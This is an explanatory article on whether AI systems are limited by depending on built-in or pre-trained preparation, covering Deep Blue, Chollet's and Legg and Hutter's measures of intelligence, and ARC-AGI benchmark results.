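# Are AI capabilities limited by dependence on narrow, hard-coded or pre-trained solutions?

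## Two ways of being able to do a task

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities in two ways. Developers can build in an ability beforehand, by writing rules, collecting data or setting up practice, or the system can work out what to do when given the task. Researchers disagree about how much current systems depend on preparation and whether that dependence limits what they can achieve.

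Deep Blue, a computer IBM built only to play chess, is a clear case of preparation. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, describes its 480 special-purpose chips. Each chip had chess built into its circuits, including a move generator made of an eight-by-eight array of logic, laid out like a chessboard. The chips judged positions using more than 8,000 features, such as king safety, pawn structure and a rook on the seventh rank. The team chose the features and tuned how much each one counted.

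An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team studied the games, designed a new chip, and added features to fix problems they had seen in the match and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They spent most of the time before the 1997 rematch improving how the machine evaluated positions. The engineers did the learning and built what they learned into the machine. Deep Thought 2, a predecessor, could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, and it could not learn to do so by playing. The engineers added a software fix, which slowed the machine down and caused new errors in its search.

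A person can usually play an unfamiliar board game passably within an evening by reading the rules and learning from her mistakes, with no preparation for that particular game. Deep Blue, which was built to play chess, could have done nothing with the same rulebook. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) observes that skill at chess is good evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, since no one is born knowing chess, but poor evidence of it in a program.

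### Skill put in beforehand

Developers today can build skill into a system in four places before it attempts a task: hand-written rules, pre-training data, reinforcement-learning environments and the software around the model.

Rules are the oldest of these. An engineer who knows what the system should do in some situation writes it down as code or, in Deep Blue's case, builds it into circuitry, and the system does exactly that. In a situation the engineer did not think of, the system does whatever its existing rules produce.

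Most current AI systems are built around large language models, which acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, the first and largest stage of their training. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment across very large amounts of text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right continuation likelier. Nobody specifies a list of skills for the model to learn, but the breadth of the data matters a good deal. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was at OpenAI when the first GPT models were developed. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. Generalisation began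 with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide scrape of the web.

After pre-training, models practise tasks in reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are settings with automatic scoring, such as a mock web browser or a spreadsheet task. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the better attempts more likely. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists environments modelled on Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, and describes how builders join several into one longer job. For example, the model may be halfway through writing software when it gets a request for a change on the mock Slack. Maths problems need a less elaborate setting. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 practised on roughly 600,000 of them, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, equate to about six years of continuous human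 effort at five minutes a problem.

The remaining place is outside the model, in the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use while it works. A developer can change the results a great deal by rewriting the harness, without changing the model's weights. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that has a model refine its answers in a loop, using feedback on each attempt. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). All the harnesses of this kind that Chollet and colleagues had seen were specific to one domain, which suggests that some of the gain came from what the developers knew about the puzzles.

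### Skill acquired on the spot

Test-time adaptation is any change a system makes to how it handles a task while working on it. The most familiar form is longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can go back if it detects an error. The amount of reasoning varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues found that on the same grid puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning, while the heavier Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. A system can also search by generating many candidate answers and testing each one. In test-time training, the system adjusts its weights on the handful of worked examples that come with a puzzle before answering it.

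In in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples or experience in its current input, without any change to its weights. Amodei gives the example of a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. An early GPT model could continue the pattern, and so perform a rough linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), though it had never seen that exact list. Some tasks can only be done with this kind of learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from the AI company DeepMind, argues that any agent with limited reasoning power will face tasks where its existing knowledge must fail, but where very fast learning from feedback can still make progress. In a game with hidden rules, for example, the player has to try something and see what happens.

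A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends. Amodei told Patel that reading a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, but described this learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than what a person learns on the job.

Continual learning would let a model make lasting improvements from experience after it has gone into use. Patel described the lack of it as a customer. His human video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. When he has a language model pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't train it to improve as he would an employee. Amodei replied that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also doubted that most of the economic value depended on it.

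### Why the two routes form a scale

A model that reasons through a new puzzle relies on what it learned in training, including concepts such as a mirror image and the habit of checking its own work. Its ability to learn from a prompt also comes from training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams when given some examples in its input. As the essayist Gwern stressed, it gained this ability through next-word prediction alone, with no special training for those tasks. Pre-training is itself a form of preparation, but it reduced the model's need for further preparation for specific tasks.

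Developers can also move a skill from the software around a model into the model itself, so that a couple of years later it looks like the model's own. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the ARC-AGI tests, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Researchers first added step-by-step reasoning to a language model from outside, and OpenAI later sold it as part of the model o1.

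People do not start from nothing either. The board-game player already knows about turns, pieces and counting. Amodei argues that the usual comparison with human learning is therefore off. A language model starts as random numbers, whereas a human brain starts with a good deal of structure from evolution. He therefore places pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. He grants that this leaves a puzzle, because models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees. He guesses that the puzzle does not matter much in practice, but this is a guess about the future of the technology that the analogy does not establish.

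Hardly any system learns a task with no preparation at all. CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu, comes close. It is a network of only 76,000 adjustable numbers that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, with no earlier data. Chollet and colleagues put its score at 20% on the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. But people designed the network with such puzzles in mind, which is also preparation. It makes more sense to ask how much a system adds to what it started with than whether its skill is prepared or acquired. Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills takes this approach.

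### Two questions in one

Whether dependence on preparation limits AI capabilities depends on two questions. Do current systems need preparation for each kind of task? If so, does that limit what they can achieve, given that preparation can be broad, cheap or automated?

A system can depend on human preparation without being limited by it. Deep Blue needed people for all of its chess knowledge, and it beat the best player in the world. A dependent system with a rich and patient developer may show no ceiling in the areas that the developer cares about. Conversely, a system that needs only a little preparation per task may be nearly useless in a job where the tasks change every day and nobody will pay to prepare it for each one.

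Preparation also takes less human work than it did in 1997. Barnett and colleagues propose having models rebuild existing programs from a specification and checking the results against the original programs, so that no human has to grade them. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which a model generates practice tasks, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, over millions of tasks if necessary. The foundation objects to this as a way of inflating test scores, but that objection may not matter to a company that only wants the task done.

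Published answers fall into three groups. Some writers see the dependence as a deep limit. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the need to train models on browsers and spreadsheets in advance as a sign that they cannot learn on the job as people do, and Chollet and colleagues hold that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, reaches only as far as the model's knowledge. Amodei holds instead that broad enough training produces general ability, so RL environments, like web text before them, need not cover every skill the model will use. The third answer is that the limit is real but money can remove it, one domain at a time. Chollet and colleagues also state this view most clearly. They hold that a domain can be automated without new science if the training data cover it well enough, a program can check the results, and somebody pays for the talent, computing power and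 data.

They can appear twice without contradiction because they think money can buy a great deal of automation but not the highly efficient adaptation that, in their view, paradigm-shifting innovation requires. Amodei is more optimistic about what money can buy, and expects existing methods to be enough for trillions of dollars of revenue. Barnett and colleagues expect training on thousands of varied environments to yield models that adapt quickly to new tasks, but concede that present RL training gives brittle skills. Both have a commercial stake, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells models and Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, builds RL environments. Much of the dispute is about how much valuable work has good data and checkable results at a price someone will pay, and how far training on one part of that work carries over to the rest.

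Several kinds of evidence are relevant. Theory can establish when a high score does not imply an ability to learn, but not how any actual system got its score. Tests on unseen puzzles and unfamiliar games help answer the first question, whether systems need preparation for each kind of task, provided that developers have not trained them on close imitations of the test. Running one model in different harnesses separates the model's contribution from the engineers'. Changing the details of familiar questions, or checking whether test questions leaked into the training data, can reveal that a score depends on memory, and a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem cannot come from a remembered answer.

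Training experiments bear on both questions. Researchers train a model on one skill and measure what happens to others, which shows how much a single round of preparation covers. Whether the need for preparation is a limit in practice also depends on what developers pay to add another kind of task, and on how well deployed systems handle work that nobody prepared them for. Evidence on these last two points is the closest to what people want to know and the hardest to interpret. Many of the cost figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and a system that fails in an office may lack the skill or only lack permission to open the right file.

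## The theory: why a high score need not show an ability to learn

Chollet's 2019 paper gives the fullest account of why a high score can mislead. He argues that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying training data. To show the effect of data, he describes about the crudest learner possible, a table that stores each situation it meets with the right response. In a new situation, the table returns the response stored for the most similar old one, so it can barely generalise. But the developer of a game-playing table can generate as many examples of the game as she likes, and once nearly every new situation is close to a stored one, the table will play well. The extra data improves its performance only at that game.

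His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. After OpenAI opened the system to the public, players who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. These weaknesses suggest that Five had learned less about the game than its victories implied, but they don't prove that it worked like a lookup table, since strong human players can have exploitable habits too.

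Developers can raise a program's score on intelligence tests in the same way. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Evans had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the method, so the program's success reflected his intelligence. IQ tests work on people because nobody is just a set of routines for answering IQ questions. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a computer could be just that, and could score respectably while being next to useless at anything else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, likewise reject chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence, because both are complex but specific tasks.

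### Levels of generalisation

A system generalises when it handles situations that differ from those it has met before. Chollet distinguishes four levels. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation, or robustness, means coping with new examples of a familiar kind. An image classifier does this when it learns from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, extends to a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would be generalising at this level. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 the only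 examples he knew of were biological: humans and possibly some other species. He placed the deep-learning systems of that time at the local level, though he allowed that later methods derived from them might do better.

A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. In CoinRun, a test for game-playing agents, the agent has to play levels it has never seen, but its developers have the program that generates the levels and can produce unlimited practice material from it. A good score is therefore evidence of system-centric generalisation only. Under the developer-aware standard, the developers are in effect part of the system,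 so anything they knew about the task counts as something the system knew. For a language model, the developers include whoever chose the training data or built the practice environments.

### The formula

Chollet attributes skill to the program that performs a task, and intelligence to the process that produced the program. In his set-up, an "intelligent system" trains on a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of behaviours for that task. The evaluation then tests only the skill program. With a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

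To measure built-in knowledge and practice in a common unit, he uses algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros contains little information because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length contains a great deal because almost no such string has a program much shorter than itself. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $r$ as input. A skill program is also a string of bits, so one can ask how much of it the learner already has and how much is missing. Even a large store of unrelated facts hardly affects the answer, because it does not shorten the missing part.

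Let $Sol_T$ be the shortest program that performs task $T$ at the required level of skill, and let $IS_0$ be the system before it starts training on the task. The system's priors are the share of the solution that it contains at the start:

$$P_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol_T) - H(Sol_T \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol_T)}$$

A value of 0 means that the system starts with nothing useful, and a value of 1 means that it contains the whole solution. Experience adds up what the training data offers at each step $t$:

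$$E_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol_T)} \sum_t \big( H(Sol_T \mid IS_t) - H(Sol_T \mid IS_t, data_t) \big)$$

Here $C$ is the curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and $IS_t$ is the system's state at step $t$. Experience includes only the relevant information at each step that the system does not yet have. If a fast learner has taken in everything useful after ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety add nothing to its experience. For a slow learner that needs the whole course, all hundred steps count, because it keeps receiving information it missed earlier.

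Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the training required:

$$GD_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(Sol_T \mid TrainSol_{T,C}, IS_0)}{H(Sol_T)}$$

$TrainSol_{T,C}$ is the shortest program that gets everything in training right. If this program also passes the evaluation, the difficulty is zero. (The paper describes the difficulty as the share of the solution that the training program and initial system explain, but its equation gives the share they leave unexplained.) Chollet gives an example with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if above zero", but it fails on a later point at −0.1 that is labeled "true". A longer program that keeps both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for uncertain future cases takes a longer program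 than fitting the training examples does.

The full definition combines these quantities:

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left( \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right)$$

$I_{IS,scope}$ is the intelligence of system $IS$ over a chosen scope, or range of tasks, and $\mathrm{Avg}$ is the average over those tasks. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $Cur_T$ is the set of curricula that bring the system to $\theta_T$. $P_C$ is the probability of a particular curriculum and is unrelated to the priors $P_{IS,T}$. Because the sum leaves out curricula that end in failure, a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score. Chollet gives a second version that uses the highest skill the system can reach instead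 of a fixed threshold.

Suppose three systems get the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. All the numbers here are invented. Systems A and B each start with 200 relevant bits. A learns from a million similar examples, each of which adds, on average, one relevant bit that A has not yet absorbed. The total is a million bits, or 1,000 times the length of the solution. B learns from three examples, which together supply the missing 800 bits. A's examples cover the task so densely that the simplest program fitting them, combined with what A had at the start, lacks only 40 bits of the solution. The same comparison for B leaves 400 bits missing. System C never trains, because its developers wrote the whole solution into it beforehand.

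| Invented values | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.00004 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the task's value and the required skill the same for all three, B's rating is about 10,000 times higher than A's, and C's is zero. Most of the gap comes from experience. If A's task had been as hard to generalise to as B's, B would still be ahead by a factor of 1,000. Experience does not depend only on the number of examples, though. If B were given another million repetitive examples after learning the task, its experience would stay at 0.8.

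### Measuring achievement instead

Legg and Hutter start from what an agent achieves. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is $\pi$ and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. Each environment $\mu$ is a game, problem or world that sends the agent observations and rewards, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. $E$, which does not stand for experience here, is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same measure that Chollet writes as $H$.

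There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. Simple environments are favoured because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want agents to score higher for expecting 10.

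Deep Blue does badly on this measure too. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial agent that only tallies which action has brought reward after each observation. They disagree with Chollet about systems prepared for nearly everything. They would call a gigantic table of precomputed answers intelligent if it did well across a huge range of environments, however it worked. They also do not count efficiency, and say that a rat with human-level learning ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But an agent that learns quickly from data does better on their measure, so they disagree with Chollet more about preparation than about the value of fast learning.

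They also disagree about whether intelligence has an absolute scale. Chollet thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, much as human physical fitness covers running and swimming but not living on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. He therefore measures AI against human tasks and human performance. Legg and Hutter want a scale that favours no species, but concede that the ranking of agents can depend on which computer one uses to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

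The idea of testing machines on tasks they were not prepared for is older than Chollet's paper. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo compared two definitions of the field. Marvin Minsky, in 1968, defined it as getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, while John McCarthy defined it as making intelligent machines. Progress had been impressive by Minsky's standard but less impressive by McCarthy's. Hernández-Orallo made McCarthy's definition more precise by setting the aim of building machines that can handle unfamiliar tasks without advance preparation. A score on a known task cannot show success at this, so he called for ability-oriented evaluation alongside the usual task-oriented kind. *Just aware enough* (2026) restates his view that task scores suit specialised systems and tests of ability suit systems that work across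 many contexts.

### Quantities nobody can compute

No program can find the shortest program for every string, so neither formula yields exact numbers for real systems. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be sound even if nobody can apply it exactly. For example, one can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice, people run many statistical tests and accept that they may have missed some pattern. If the definition were instead passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

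Approximations are also possible. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, uses a related measure that can be computed because it takes running time into account. The test rates letter sequences by complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", is rated 9. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried the harder task of turning the full measure of achievement into a practical test. Chollet did not calculate his formula for any real system. He offered it as a guide for research and hoped that a usable approximation of generalisation difficulty would follow.

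Researchers who want a figure now often measure money instead. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) tracked how much models improved with experience at chess, Go and Hex, and estimated the cost of reaching 90% of each model's improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved at a rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000, against 57 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The paper acknowledges that these figures depend on what the companies charge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) presents cost gaps of more than a thousandfold between equally accurate systems as support for Chollet's framework. This overstates the support, because the cheaper system may have started with most of the answer while the more expensive one learned from very little data. Chollet himself treats efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate from efficiency in information.

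### Where pre-training belongs

The formula counts whatever is in the system at the start of training as priors, and what it receives afterwards as experience. For a language model, it is not obvious when training starts. Pre-training counts as experience if the starting point is a model with random weights, but as priors if the starting point is when the finished model is given a new puzzle.

The formula adds priors and experience together but measures them differently, so the score depends on which of the two pre-training counts as. Priors include only the relevant information that the system retained, and can never exceed 1. Experience also includes relevant information that the system repeatedly received but failed to absorb, and has no upper limit. To use invented numbers again, suppose that a pre-trained model already contains half the solution to a puzzle and gets the other half from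 the examples. Priors plus experience then come to 1. If experience were counted from before pre-training, the total might be in the thousands, and the same model would get a far lower score for the same performance.

Human evolution, to which Amodei partly likened pre-training, raises the same problem. Chollet counts only what evolution left in the brain. He relies on the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that people start life with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and the geometry of space. He adds that this inheritance must be modest, because natural selection changes the genome slowly and can encode only features of the world that stay stable for a very long time. In his view, these priors make fast human learning possible.

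By the same reasoning, pre-training should count as the knowledge it left in the weights. That seems right for predicting how a finished model will handle its next unfamiliar task. The count should instead start from the initial random weights if the aim is to judge how well a training method turns data into skill. Both starting points are valid, but it is unfair to compare a machine and a human using a different one for each.

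Some comparisons with people are still unsound. Chollet thinks that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He says that nobody should use a test based on innate human knowledge to benchmark an AI system with more extensive priors. Taken literally, that excludes every large language model. One can still give such a model the test if the tasks make no use of its extra knowledge, but then the result depends on whether its training data contained similar tasks.

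*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises two further doubts about measuring learning efficiency. The first is that it presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula does not need one, because it adds up everything a system uses to reach a fixed level of skill. The choice of level can still reverse the ranking, if one system reaches a passable level sooner but another is first to reach an excellent one. The second doubt is that it is unclear which kind of learning to measure, since people learn continuously by interacting with the world while most AI systems learn in a separate training phase. This is harder to answer, because a model that learns within its context and one that learns by changing its weights may rank differently, and Chollet's definition gives no reason to favour either.

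### Inefficient and capable

In the invented example, A and B do the task equally well. A reached that level inefficiently, but this doesn't limit what it can do. Chollet says that high skill and high intelligence are different, and he uses a separate term, "potential", for the highest skill a system can reach. A system can therefore have low intelligence in his sense and still have enormous potential.

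*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) goes further and defines intelligence by the quality of a system's output, which makes learning ability a separate dimension. Under this definition, a language model with frozen weights and fully deterministic behaviour would be intelligent in any domain where it gave consistently correct answers, even though the paper holds that such a model cannot learn at all. The board-game results in *Agent Plasticity* offer small-scale support for this separation. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest performance of any model, but its efficiency per dollar was about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

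The definition alone therefore cannot show that dependence on preparation limits AI capabilities. It must also be true that nobody can supply enough preparation for some valuable tasks, and that inefficient learners fail at them. Chollet made both claims in 2019. He argued that collecting data dense enough for a local generaliser is impractical for most high-value real-world uses, and cited research in which 30 million driving situations were not enough to teach a deep-learning model to drive by plain imitation. Both claims are empirical and can become outdated when data gets cheaper or methods improve. Preparation may also make the next task easier to learn, as pre-training did for GPT-3.

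### What the theory demands of a test

If a system can score well through hard-coded solutions or prior training, a test of learning ability has to use tasks it could not have been prepared for. Chollet requires the tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, which in practice means keeping them secret. He criticizes the C-Test because generating new tasks with a fixed program is not enough, since a developer who worked out the program could solve every task it produces.

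The test's designers should also list all the prior knowledge it assumes. Chollet would allow only innate human knowledge, which excludes language and even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means. The designers should limit or measure the experience a system gets. Chollet proposes, for example, taking an AI trained on a game such as Dota 2, giving it related games that its developers have not seen, and measuring how much experience it needs to reach a set standard in each. One practical way to measure experience is to count a player's actions. Humans should take the same test, with the same standard of success and a similar amount of practice.

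A test can meet all these demands and still measure something narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that the skill-acquisition approach may measure aptitude for just one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet accepts that a test needs validity, meaning evidence that success on it predicts success at other things. When he published ARC-AGI-1, the set of grid puzzles he built on this theory, he listed the test's unproven validity among its weaknesses.

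## Puzzles nobody had seen: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's attempt at a test that nobody could prepare for. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer with a single wrong cell scores nothing.

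*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* illustrates the format with a puzzle that has two example pairs. In each pair, the first grid contains red lines, and the second contains the same lines with cyan diamonds around them. A person comparing the grids notices that the rule keeps the lines and adds diamonds, each symmetrical about its red line. She then works out from the examples how far a diamond extends, because one extra cell would make the answer wrong, and draws diamonds around the red lines in the test grid. She needs to know what a line and a reflection are, but no facts from school or books.

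Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one helps little with the next. Three examples are also too few for the usual statistical methods, which learn from thousands. As a further safeguard, Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and held back 200. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built around the test, the organisers test commercial models on 100 "semi-private" hidden puzzles over the internet, so a company could in principle record them. They keep the other 100 fully private by running contestants' submitted programs on a machine with no internet connection.

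Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average person does less well. In a New York University study, workers from an online marketplace for small paid jobs solved an average of 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

### What each method brought with it

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner, known as icecuber, hand-coded a library of grid operations. For each puzzle, the program tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into the right output, then applied that one to the test grid. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles. No entry that used deep learning got above 1%.

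Neither the program nor its author had seen the private puzzles, but the author could study the public ones and guess which operations the private ones would need. The organisers later pooled the 2020 entries, which all used variations on this kind of search, and found that together they had solved 49% of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the test gave no useful signal of progress towards general intelligence. Although the puzzles' rules were new, many combined operations that a person could prepare in advance.

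Language models at first did worse than icecuber's program. GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation puzzles when researchers asked it directly for the answers. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%. Pre-training on vast amounts of text had helped these models very little on these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first.

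GPT-4o had enough knowledge to write many of the right programs for these puzzles, but it needed a way to check and revise its guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, supplied one and put a good deal of work into the prompts. He had the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model repair the most promising ones. This solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles. GPT-4o had solved 5% before, with the same weights. More searching would have raised the score further, but Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% this way would take about 100 million programs per puzzle.

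Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's own examples, did best in the 2024 competition. The teams had only three examples per puzzle, so they also trained on altered copies, such as rotated or recoloured versions. The adapted model then predicted the test grid directly. MindsAI, the team that pioneered the method on these puzzles, raised its private score from 33% to 55.5% in five months. It kept its code secret, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. No language-model system that predicted the grid directly with frozen weights scored above 11%.

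That gap is good evidence that adapting to the individual puzzle matters, but it does not show that adaptation was enough, because the leading teams also prepared their models for this test. Researchers had released 400,000 extra puzzles in the ARC style and a program that produced unlimited new examples for the 400 public training puzzles. MindsAI trained its model on synthetic puzzles and on the public evaluation set before it was tested on the private puzzles.

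The scores sometimes showed signs of this preparation. A test-time training system by Akyürek and colleagues solved 62.8% of the public evaluation puzzles but only 47.5% of the semi-private ones. The organisers treat a difference of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system has learned the particular material its developers worked with. Greenblatt's scores on the two sets were a point apart.

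OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then beat all of these systems. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version had scored 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles at its highest-compute setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the cost at $4,500 a puzzle. OpenAI had included three-quarters of the public training puzzles in the model's training data. This was within the rules, since those puzzles are meant to teach the format, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them. The result therefore does not show how well o3 would have done on a type of puzzle that was absent from its training data.

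A year later the cost had fallen to under $12 a puzzle, with GPT-5.2 Pro scoring 90.5%. The survey attributes most of the saving to the model making fewer attempts in parallel.

### A harder set in the same format

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the coloured grids but making the rules more complex. In many puzzles, the solver has to carry out several steps, each depending on the previous result, or apply a rule that changes with the context. This makes blind search through combinations of operations much less effective. People take about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

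The designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Reports therefore often list a human score of 100% beside the AI scores, but that is the score of the group as a whole, and the average participant got 60%.

In the 2025 competition, the best private score was 24%. The winning team, NVARC, consisted of two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. They used a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), small by current standards, and combined test-time training with a lot of synthetic data. Their system cost about 20 cents a puzzle. The contest allows very little computing, with a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which describes the entries as "purpose-built".

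*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach their scores, and takes this to confirm that AI reasoning depends on knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that a small model on a tight budget needed heavy preparation. A larger model with more time to reason might need less.

Other entrants used hardly any prior training. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and no pre-training on text. It produces an answer, then revises it up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which starts from random weights for every puzzle, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training another small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics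 card. It learned from the public training puzzles and the examples in the evaluation puzzles, while the test answers stayed hidden.

These systems show that a solver can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without training on text, so high scores on that test need not come from a language model's vast knowledge. They also show that the puzzles have much in common. Vakde says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. His network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

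Hand-written knowledge still helps too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for a short program that explains the examples, guided by pattern detectors based on the basic human concepts that the test assumes. Case and Danger report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

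Commercial models, which have no such spending limit, improved much faster. ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best of them in December 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the scores from June 2026 onwards.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| Early December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
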